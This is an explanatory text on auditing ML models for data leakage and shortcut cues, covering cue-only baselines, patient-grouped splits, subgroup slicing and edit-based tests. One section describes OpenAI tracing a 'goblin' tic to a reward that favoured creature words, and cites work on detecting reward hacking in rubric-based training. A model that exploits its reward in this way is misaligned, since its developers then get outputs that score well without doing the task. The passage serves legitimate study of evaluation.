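Two cues that each predict the label weakly can predict it well together. The second step is therefore to train a simple model on only the listed cues and compare its score with the full model's. In the hospital example, a rule that uses only the mark scores 90%, the same as F and M. A score of 90% is thus no evidence that a model uses the lungs, though this comparison doesn't show which of the two models uses the mark.

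In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans. Their cue-only model used file size, pixel dimensions and compression settings to separate scans with a tumour from those without, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 96.7%, and the best of nine networks reached 98.9%. The collection merges several sources, and the tumour-free scans came from a different source than most of the tumour scans. The networks are not given the file headers, but the pixels can retain traces of where a scan came from.

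The method also works on text. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026), a model given only information about how each dialogue was constructed, including its source dataset and template, scored 0.995 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each class equal weight.

Toufah and colleagues, who work for a company that develops mammography software, turned the comparison into a gate that data must pass before training. If a simple model predicts the label from the cues with an AUC above 0.60, work stops until someone has investigated. On a public copy of the King Abdulaziz mammograms, image dimensions alone gave an AUC of 0.979. Resizing every image to the same dimensions did not solve the problem, because four measures of texture still gave 0.85. Whether a third dataset, CBIS-DDSM, passed depended on how they scored it. Image dimensions gave an average of 0.654 over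 20 random splits, but 0.588 and 0.563 on the official splits of its two parts. Toufah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the average after seeing the results. A team that uses such a gate should fix both the threshold and the split in advance.

A cue-only model's score also depends on which data it is scored on. On a collection of chest X-rays, Vangala and colleagues' header model scored 99.2% in cross-validation within the training data but 49.6%, no better than chance, on the official test set. Scoring it only on the test set would have missed a cue that a network could still learn in training.

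A cue is harmless if the full model cannot detect it in its input. Drenkow and colleagues therefore score each recorded attribute on utility (how well it predicts the label) and detectability (how well a network can recover it from the input). In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year and the original image height and width had the highest combined scores, even after resizing. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility.

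### Looking for leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give an example of data leakage from a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. To find such fields, the team asks when each value was created and whether it would be available when the model makes its prediction. A drain inserted after the diagnosis fails this test if the model is meant to help make the diagnosis.

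Leakage can also enter during processing. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome for that category. If a team computes these averages before setting the test data aside, the averages include the test answers. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found that this mistake raised AUC by an average of 2.42 percentage points on tabular data, while using test labels to choose features raised it by 1.93. Teams can avoid both mistakes by splitting the data first and computing everything from the training part. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which measures many kinds of leakage across 2,047 datasets, argues that teams should prioritize the kinds with the largest effects, since some barely change the score.

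Kapoor and Narayanan's survey drew wide attention to how common leakage is. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Every review had found leakage, and together the reviews had found errors in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types, from having no test set to testing on unrepresentative data. The last type includes a pneumonia model that failed to generalise to another hospital, so M's shortcut could also count as leakage by their definition. They also reanalysed studies that claimed complex models were far better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

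The survey collects known failures, so it gives no rate for science as a whole. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the two researchers' running list, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. That year, they and 17 colleagues published guidelines with 32 recommended practices (Lyon, 2024). *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found improper splits in 41 of 95 articles on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain recordings. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with some form of leakage and 86% for those without. These are different studies with different data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

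### Finding duplicates

The same record can end up in both the training and the test data, especially when a collection merges older ones. Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies, but it misses a scan that someone has resized or saved again. Vangala and colleagues shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, corrected for brightness and contrast, and treated any pair with a correlation of at least 0.98 as duplicates. By this criterion, 28.8% of the test images in the main brain-tumour collection had a duplicate in the training data.

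They also found that 82.9% of a second collection was in the first. External validation means testing a model on data from an institution, place or period that supplied no training data. Anyone who trained a model on the first collection and used the second for external validation would mostly be testing it on images from its training data.

The method for detecting duplicates also needs testing. A standard perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar short codes, flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates. Medical scans of the same body part look too much alike for such a coarse comparison. Running the detector on data known to have no duplicates quickly reveals these false matches.

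Removing the duplicates raised the networks' balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points on average, and the weakest networks gained most. The duplicated images may have been harder than the rest, or the networks may not have memorised individual images. The benchmark still linked source to diagnosis and still contained different scans of the same patients, so the stable score doesn't show that the benchmark was sound. On Sharma's tabular data, by contrast, duplicates raised AUC by 1.52 points.

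### Splitting by patient, site or date

Even when two films of one patient are not duplicates, having one in the training set can give away the diagnosis for the other in the test set. Suppose every patient in a hospital's data has three films from a single illness, all with the same diagnosis, and the developers hold out a random 20% of films. For a given test film, the chance that both of the patient's other films are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. About 96% of test films therefore have at least one other film of the same patient in the training set.

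Now take a classifier that reads an unfamiliar patient's lungs with 80% accuracy. When it has trained on another film of the same patient, it recognises the patient half the time, from the shape of the ribs, say, and repeats the diagnosis it learned. Its accuracy on familiar patients is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90%. Under the random split it scores

0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 80 = 89.6%.

A grouped split puts all of a patient's films in either the training set or the test set. The model is then tested only on patients it hasn't seen, and its score falls to 80%. This is the relevant score if the hospital wants to diagnose new patients.

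Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured this effect on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with no exact duplicates. Each patient had only one type of tumour, so a network that recognised the patient could identify the tumour type. ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 98.2% under a random split to 93.9% under a split grouped by patient, and three other networks lost between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The random split also made ResNet-50's confidence look more trustworthy, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 under the grouped split. A follow-up experiment could not establish whether the networks recognised patients or something else that a patient's scans share, such as the scanner.

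The difference can be much larger. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites a comparison on one dataset in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% once all of a person's brain slices were kept on the same side of the train-test split. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that earlier work in pathology found inflation of up to 41 points when tissue from the same patient appeared on both sides.

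How records should be grouped before splitting depends on the new cases the model will be used on. A bank that wants to score new customers should keep each customer's loans in the same split, and a supplier that wants to sell to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals. Related records are easy to overlook. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) examines random splits that put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set. Toufah and colleagues found that combining the two parts of CBIS-DDSM put 31 patients in both the training and test sets, although each part's official split had no such overlap.

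A model that will predict future cases needs an out-of-time test, which uses cases later than those in the training data. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out that splitting by date alone still allows a returning patient to appear on both sides. A team may therefore need to split by patient as well. A clinic that will use the model mainly on patients it already knows is an exception, because some overlap between training and test patients then resembles real use.

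Catching M requires splitting the data by machine or site. Grouping by patient alone would miss it, because the pneumonia ward's machine also marks new patients' films.

### Cues that are harmless and cues that nobody listed

Auditing the data can show that a cue predicts the label, which makes it a suspect, but not whether a particular model uses it. Two models trained on the same data get the same audit results, even if they rely on the cue to different degrees. In a study of encrypted traffic, blanking the packets' sequence and acknowledgement numbers in one VPN dataset cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, but a decision tree's only from 96.6% to 95.2%.

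A modest cue-only score also does not rule out shortcuts. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) built an artificial question-answering benchmark on which metadata alone achieved 64% of the full system's accuracy. The evidence supplied with each question did not account for the rest, because swapping it between questions made no difference to the score. Shao found no natural benchmark that behaved this way, but the example shows why a team also has to alter the inputs and check whether the answers change.

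The audit is also limited to cues that someone has thought of or recorded. Toufah and colleagues had not planned to check the two parts of the Chinese database, and did so only after a general measure of texture reached 0.63, above the threshold. They kept only the first part, which passed the checks on image size and texture, as their working dataset. Later they tried the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.993 because the file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A network that is given only pixels does not receive the serial number, but scans with neighbouring numbers may come from the same period or machine. Toufah and colleagues did not test whether anything in the images follows the order of the list.

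## Breaking scores down by subgroup

Developers can often measure how much a model relies on a suspect cue by scoring it separately on subgroups of the held-out films they already have, though the results depend on which subgroups they choose.

### Crossing the cue with the label

M's reliance on the mark shows up only when the team splits the films by both mark and diagnosis, which separates the conflict cases (pneumonia without the mark, or the mark without pneumonia) from the agreeing cases. Splitting by the mark alone would not reveal it. Of the 500 marked films, 450 show pneumonia and 50 do not. If M's accuracies of 96% on agreeing cases and 36% on conflict cases hold whatever the diagnosis, it gets 432 + 18 = 450 of the marked films right, which is 90%. Its accuracy on the unmarked films is also 90%, and splitting by diagnosis alone gives 90% for both groups.

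| Slice | Films | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark present | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Mark absent | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| No pneumonia | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Mark agrees with diagnosis | 900 | 90% | 96% |
| Mark conflicts with diagnosis | 100 | 90% | 36% |

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each combination of cue and label and reported worst-group (or worst-slice) accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Their Waterbirds benchmark has four groups because it places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the model tells blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs and the cue is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On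 MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another and the cue is words like "never", they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

Average and worst-group accuracy can favour different models, so a team that compares only averages may release the model with the lower worst-group accuracy. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the CelebA network's average accuracy rose to 95.8%, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%. A second network, trained with the same penalty to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, scored 93.5% on average and 86.7% on its worst group.

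A worst-group score describes only the mix of cases in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered that mix in three benchmarks, for instance by changing which species made up the minority group of birds. One training method that had done very well on the original data then lost about 34.7%. Similarly, a model's score on conflict cases from a hospital's children's ward might poorly predict its score on conflict cases among adults.

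### How many cases a slice needs

Small slices give uncertain scores. If a model has accuracy p on n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

On the 100 conflict cases, F scored 90% and M scored 36%. Allowing for sampling error, F's true accuracy on such cases is probably between 84% and 96%, and M's is probably between 27% and 45%. These ranges are far apart, so the existing test data are easily enough to distinguish the two models.

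A shortcut that a model uses less often takes more data to detect. A model that relies on the mark in only 5% of cases and otherwise reads the lungs with 90% accuracy would score 90.5% on agreeing cases and 85.5% on conflict cases. With 900 agreeing cases and 100 conflict cases, the measured gap would be 5 ± 7 points, so the team could not distinguish it from zero.

To find the size of slice required for a margin d, the team solves the formula for n:

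n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 3 points takes about 384 cases. To get that many conflict cases, the team needs about 3,840 held-out films if one film in ten is a conflict case, or about 7,680 if one in twenty is. Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, so five films of one patient provide less information than one film from each of five patients.

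The formula doesn't work for very small slices. It would give a model that is right on 10 cases out of 10 a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a corrected version, puts the model's accuracy between 72% and 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for testing medical-imaging models by subgroup, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size.

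Their examples also show how the choice of measure can mislead. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but mainly because some subgroups contained more cancers than others. AUC, which does not depend on how common the disease is, showed no significant differences. On chest X-rays, the share of films with a finding that a model recognised differed between racial groups, but AUC again did not differ significantly. The model ranked films about equally well in each group, but the single cut-off for calling a film normal fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

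Breaking scores down by both cue and label removes the effect of disease rates, because every patient in a subgroup such as "pneumonia without the mark" has the same diagnosis. A model may still recognise healthy lungs better than diseased ones, so the fairest comparison is between marked and unmarked films with the same diagnosis.

### Testing many slices at once

A team that tests 20 slices at the 5% level accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Worst-slice accuracy has the same weakness, because it is the lowest of many uncertain scores. If a model is 90% accurate everywhere and the team scores it on 20 slices of 50 films each, accuracy on the worst slice will average below 82%.

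The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 slices a gap counts as a finding only if it would arise by chance at most 0.25% of the time. If a model scores 80% on one slice of 50 films and 90% on everything else, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That is low enough if the team tested only that slice, but not if it tested 20. M's gap on the conflict cases is large enough to remain significant after any such correction. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It orders the results by how likely they would be to arise by chance, starting with the least likely, then compares the first with 5%/20, the second with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Other methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, which suits a broad search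 better.

Sutariya and Petersen also reduce the number of tests by comparing each subgroup with one complementary group instead of with every other subgroup. The complementary group reverses every attribute, so the complement of "female and under 25" is "not female and 25 or over". This could hide a shortcut if a team entered the mark and the diagnosis as attributes, because the complement of "mark without pneumonia" would be "pneumonia without the mark", the other half of the conflict cases. M scores 36% on both, so the test would find no difference between them. Comparing the conflict cases with all the remaining films avoids the problem.

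These corrections don't work if the team looks at the results first and then counts only the slices that stood out. Testing those slices on fresh data solves this problem. *SubROC* (2025), a method that searches combinations of attributes for subgroups with unusual performance, splits the data in two. It searches one half, then checks each subgroup it found against 1,000 random samples of the other half that match the subgroup's size and balance of labels.

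Strict corrections for multiple comparisons also hide real weaknesses in small slices. Before release, a false alarm may take someone an afternoon to investigate, while a missed shortcut reaches patients. It therefore makes sense to use a loose threshold for the first search and a strict one when retesting the flagged slices on fresh data. A slice that looked bad by luck has only a 5% chance of failing a second, independent test at the 5% level.

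### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

A team can break scores down by label and cue only if someone has recorded the cue. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unrecognised subgroups within a diagnosis that can affect a model's performance, and they looked for such subgroups in three ways.

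The first method was to have a radiologist label finer categories in the test data. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This approach is thorough but covers only the categories that someone thinks to label.

A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. Labelling the drains showed that the model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Doctors insert a drain as treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

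Finally, they used an algorithm to cluster the chest X-rays by the network's internal representations. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. On X-rays of limbs, however, clustering barely separated the subgroups they already knew about. Metal implants, for instance, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

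### How slice-discovery algorithms work

Slice-discovery algorithms build on this clustering idea to search for groups that nobody has named. One of the best known, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), has three steps.

1. **Embed.** Domino turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, with a network such as CLIP. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so it places a picture of a snowy road near the words "snowy road".
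2. **Slice.** It assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden slices, each with its own typical vectors, true labels and predictions, and finds the slices that best fit the data. The likelihood of an image under a slice is P(vector) × P(label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ. A larger γ favours groups with the same type of error, and a smaller one favours groups that look alike.
3. **Describe.** It averages the vectors in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector fits the remainder best.

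Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice. It found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. They warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

When a cue correlated with the label, as it does in the shortcut case, simply sorting examples by true label and predicted label beat Domino's more complex clustering step. M shows why this can work. Of its 50 false alarms, 32 carry the scanner mark, although only 50 of the 500 healthy films do. F's 50 false alarms would include about five marked films, the same share as among all healthy films. Someone who looked at M's false alarms side by side could spot the mark without any algorithm.

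### How far to trust a discovered slice

A slice is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer-science students groups of images on which an object detector did badly. For each group, the students described where they thought the detector failed, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

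By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct. The algorithms select for errors, so a slice can contain the few failures from a group that the model mostly handles well. Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of the algorithms' slices they did not all give the same description.

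*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on benchmarks with known weak groups. For an ordinary network on Waterbirds, 53% of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching slices belonged to the right group, but only 5% of all the images in those slices did. A developer who looked only at the top ten would greatly overestimate how well the slices matched the group. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that researchers mainly report precision among the top-ranked images because slices can split and merge, which makes it hard to say what share of a weak group an algorithm has found.

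Konforti and colleagues' own method was right on 78% to 100% of the top ten images, depending on the benchmark and how they trained the model. It works only on models that first predict a list of named concepts and base their answer on those concepts. In Waterbirds, the list included the background, so someone had already named the cue. The method is a good way to find which listed cue causes trouble, but a poor test of whether an algorithm can find an unlisted one.

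In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two cues to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and treated only the lines as known. Comparing scores for images with and without the lines missed the much larger performance gaps that the tag caused. A simplified version of Domino, which searches for subgroups automatically, found groups that captured these gaps without labels for either cue.

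The larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 real chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the slices on validation data and scored them on separate test data, with Wilson intervals and a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered slices, and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age and sex.

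The worst group's low accuracy partly reflects the method, which groups films by the model's predictions as well as their appearance. In this group the model called almost every film positive, so its accuracy, 61%, equals the share of patients who had the condition. The second-worst group, at 76%, is more informative because it contained many pacemakers, which suggests a shortcut. Retraining with that group as a label raised balanced accuracy on films with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but with only 200 annotated films in the test set, the gain could be due to chance. Some other groups had no explanation in the records. Two with similar descriptions differed by 24 points in the share of enlarged hearts the model detected.

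This kind of search could also miss a scanner mark. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their vectors may not record how a machine took the image. This is less of a problem for shortcuts when the vectors come from the tested model, because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the tested model's vectors generally worked much worse than CLIP's, but the difference was far smaller for correlated cues.

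Even when a slice is genuinely weak, the cause may be unclear. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that the failures in one slice may come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of real evidence in the images. A discovered slice is best used to suggest cues for the list, which the team then checks on new cases.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

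Slices can also show where a habit is concentrated, even when it can't be scored as right or wrong. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. When the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, the company looked at which users were seeing them and found that they were especially common among users of the "Nerdy" personality.

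Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is 66.7/2.5 = 26.7 times their proportional share. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, or 0.34 times their proportional share, so the rate of mentions was about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

This narrowed the search but did not establish the cause. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which might have produced the goblins without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward generally scored answers higher when they contained those words. OpenAI then tracked creature mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and both rose by nearly the same proportion.

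According to OpenAI, the words spread because some rewarded answers became training examples for later models. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before the company found the cause. Anyone who tracked only the Nerdy personality's answers would have missed this increase. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

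Ordinary evaluations had not flagged the habit because mentioning a goblin does not make an answer wrong. The choice of test prompts probably mattered too. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, another OpenAI publication, developers generally choose pre-release prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts poorly represent the everyday conversations in which a verbal tic becomes noticeable.

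A team could instead compare how often each word appears in the old and new models' answers to ordinary prompts. The team would need to correct for multiple tests, because checking 20,000 words at the 5% level would produce about 1,000 false alarms. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that similarly looked for suspicious patterns in a model's outputs, then examined earlier versions to find when each pattern began to rise sharply. The paper reports three successes and one borderline case, mostly with habits of wording or structure. Subtler patterns may need other methods, according to the paper.

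### When the data hold no conflict cases

If the mark agreed with the diagnosis in all 1,000 films, the conflict slice would be empty, and M would rank higher even on worst-slice accuracy. Slice discovery would not help either, because it searches for groups of errors, and M would make none by following the mark. The breast-scan networks that relied on field strength, for example, made hardly any errors on their validation images.

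Conflict cases may be too common to ignore even if a sample contains none. If there are none among 1,000 randomly chosen films, the team can be 95% confident only that they make up less than about 0.3% of films from the same source. A hospital that takes 100,000 films a year could still have about 300 of them. This limit does not apply to a hospital with different scanners, where half the films could be conflict cases.

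## Removing or changing parts of the input

When the scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in every film, developers can make the missing conflict cases by editing films. They change one part of a film that the model has already classified and compare the model's answers to the two versions. Because both versions come from the same film, the result doesn't depend on whether conflict cases are harder than the rest.

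### Three kinds of test

A partial-input test removes the evidence that the task requires and checks whether the model still scores above chance. Suppose the developers cover the lungs in all 1,000 films and leave the mark visible. Half the patients have pneumonia, so F's accuracy falls to chance, 50%. M still relies on the mark in 60% of cases and is right in 90% of those. In the other 40% it performs at chance, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

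For an invariance test, the developers erase the mark from films that have it and add it to films that don't. Neither edit should change a model's answers. F's answers stay the same, while M's change in the 60% of cases where it relies on the mark. The test doesn't require the correct diagnosis, so it also works on films that no doctor has labelled.

A counterfactual test makes a minimal edit that should change the answer. The developers could replace the lungs in each film with those of a patient with the opposite diagnosis and leave the mark alone. F is right 90% of the time before and after the edit, so if its errors are independent, it changes its answer on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of films. M can change its answer only on the 40% of films where it uses the lungs, so it does so on 0.4 × 82% = 33% of films.

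| Edit | Ideal result | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the lungs, keep the mark | 50% accuracy | 50% | 74% |
| Add or erase the mark | No answers change | 0% change | 60% change |
| Swap in lungs with the opposite diagnosis | All answers change | 82% change | 33% change |

Invariance and counterfactual tests work best together, because a model that labels every film healthy passes any invariance test, and a model that changes its output whenever the image changes can pass a counterfactual test.

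### What a partial-input score can prove

Researchers worked out the limits of partial-input tests on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise, such as "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", and a hypothesis, such as "He is eating food", and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). This should require the premise. But in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, these models clearly beat always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label in SNLI, one of the best-known datasets, and their habits became cues. Words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in hypotheses that contradicted the premise.

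A hypothesis-only baseline is a cue-only model, so it can show that the data contain a cue but not whether a model trained on both sentences uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, relied on such cues. RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% when trained on hypotheses alone. They picked examples that the hypothesis-only version or a simple word-based model had got right, since these were the most likely to contain a cue. They then rewrote the premises by hand to change the right answer, leaving the hypotheses unchanged.

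The full RoBERTa model correctly labeled 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples in five of the six kinds of label change. In the sixth, where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, it was right only 42% of the time, so it may still have relied on the hypothesis in some of those cases. The simple word-based model labeled only 16% of the edited examples correctly overall. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that a model might ignore the context, but not proof that it does.

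*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a trained model uses the premise by replacing it with one from another, randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Deleting the premise may seem simpler, but the result is ambiguous. The model never saw half an example in training, so its answer may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than how it usually decides.

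Across ten datasets and four tasks, Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3, an early large language model, became more accurate but changed its answer less often when part of the input was swapped, which is another reason not to trust accuracy alone. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a random premise is usually about a different subject, so a model may only need to notice that the two sentences have nothing in common.

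### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted ideas from software testing to create CheckList, the best-known attempt to make such tests routine. CheckList is a grid. Its rows are abilities that a language task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers, and invariance tests work as described above. Directional tests make an edit that should shift the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

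Ribeiro and colleagues tried the grid on three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's rating of 20.8% of tweets, Amazon's of 14.8% and Microsoft's of 7.0%. All three services failed on at least 90% of constructed sentences that ended with a negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Measuring accuracy on ordinary test sentences that contain a negation would not necessarily have exposed this problem. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of those but failed on 84.8% of the constructed sentences.

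Simple sentences can also test whether a model follows a stereotype when the text contradicts it. One test gave a BERT question-answering model sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the roles were reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the method helps people find faults. The Microsoft team behind the sentiment service already tested it extensively, but found many previously unknown bugs in about five hours with CheckList. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. Most of the gain thus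 came from the list, which gave people specific abilities to test, even though the tools raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) liken small controlled edits of the input to unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers run on each piece of code. They observed that teams rarely made such edits part of a standard process, even for critical systems. Tests of this kind were also rare in Cannavale and colleagues' survey of open-source test code, which suggests that this has not changed much.

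### Making an edit and checking it

Testers mainly edit inputs using templates, human rewriters or generative models. A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "I didn't {verb} the {thing}", which a program fills from word lists. CheckList speeds up this process by having a language model suggest words for a blank, and a person then sorts the suggestions. Templates give full control over the wording, but the sentences are plain and a mistake in the template affects every example. Human rewriters produce more natural and varied edits, but they are slow, and Srikanth and Rudinger's whole set had 600 examples. Generative models can rewrite thousands of texts or images, but they may change more than the tester asked for.

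The simplest check is whether the edit worked as intended. If the cue is a word, a program can confirm that it is gone, but it usually takes a person to confirm that the right answer is now what the tester thinks it is. In the RoBERTa study, one of the two researchers edited each example and the other labelled it without seeing the original answer or the intended new one. Their agreement was 0.78 and 0.76 on the two halves of the set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples from each dataset by hand and found that the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. The lowest figure was for questions about photographs, probably because a question such as "What color are this person's shoes?" can fit many pictures.

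It is harder to show that the edit changed nothing else. If the hospital's developers cover the scanner mark with a black rectangle, the model may react to the rectangle as well as to the missing mark. To separate the two effects, the developers run a control in which they put the same rectangle over an empty corner of the film and count how many answers change. If 60% change when the rectangle covers the mark and 2% change when it covers the empty corner, hiding the mark accounts for nearly all of the effect.

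Faulty edits also limit how small an effect a test can detect. If 6% of the edits in an invariance test accidentally change the right answer, even a perfect model will change 6% of its answers, so a team learns very little from seeing a model change 7% of its answers.

### Finding text cues and confirming them with edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a four-step method that combines an automatic search for cues with edits that test whether a model uses them. The paper applies the method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, the language-inference benchmark in which words like "never" are associated with the contradiction label.

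1. **Propose.** A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can run, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It suggested 625.
2. **Filter.** After removing faulty and duplicate rules, the program keeps those that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Of 172 distinct rules, it selected the ten best.
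3. **Screen.** The program looks at conflict cases, where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the model still predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often.
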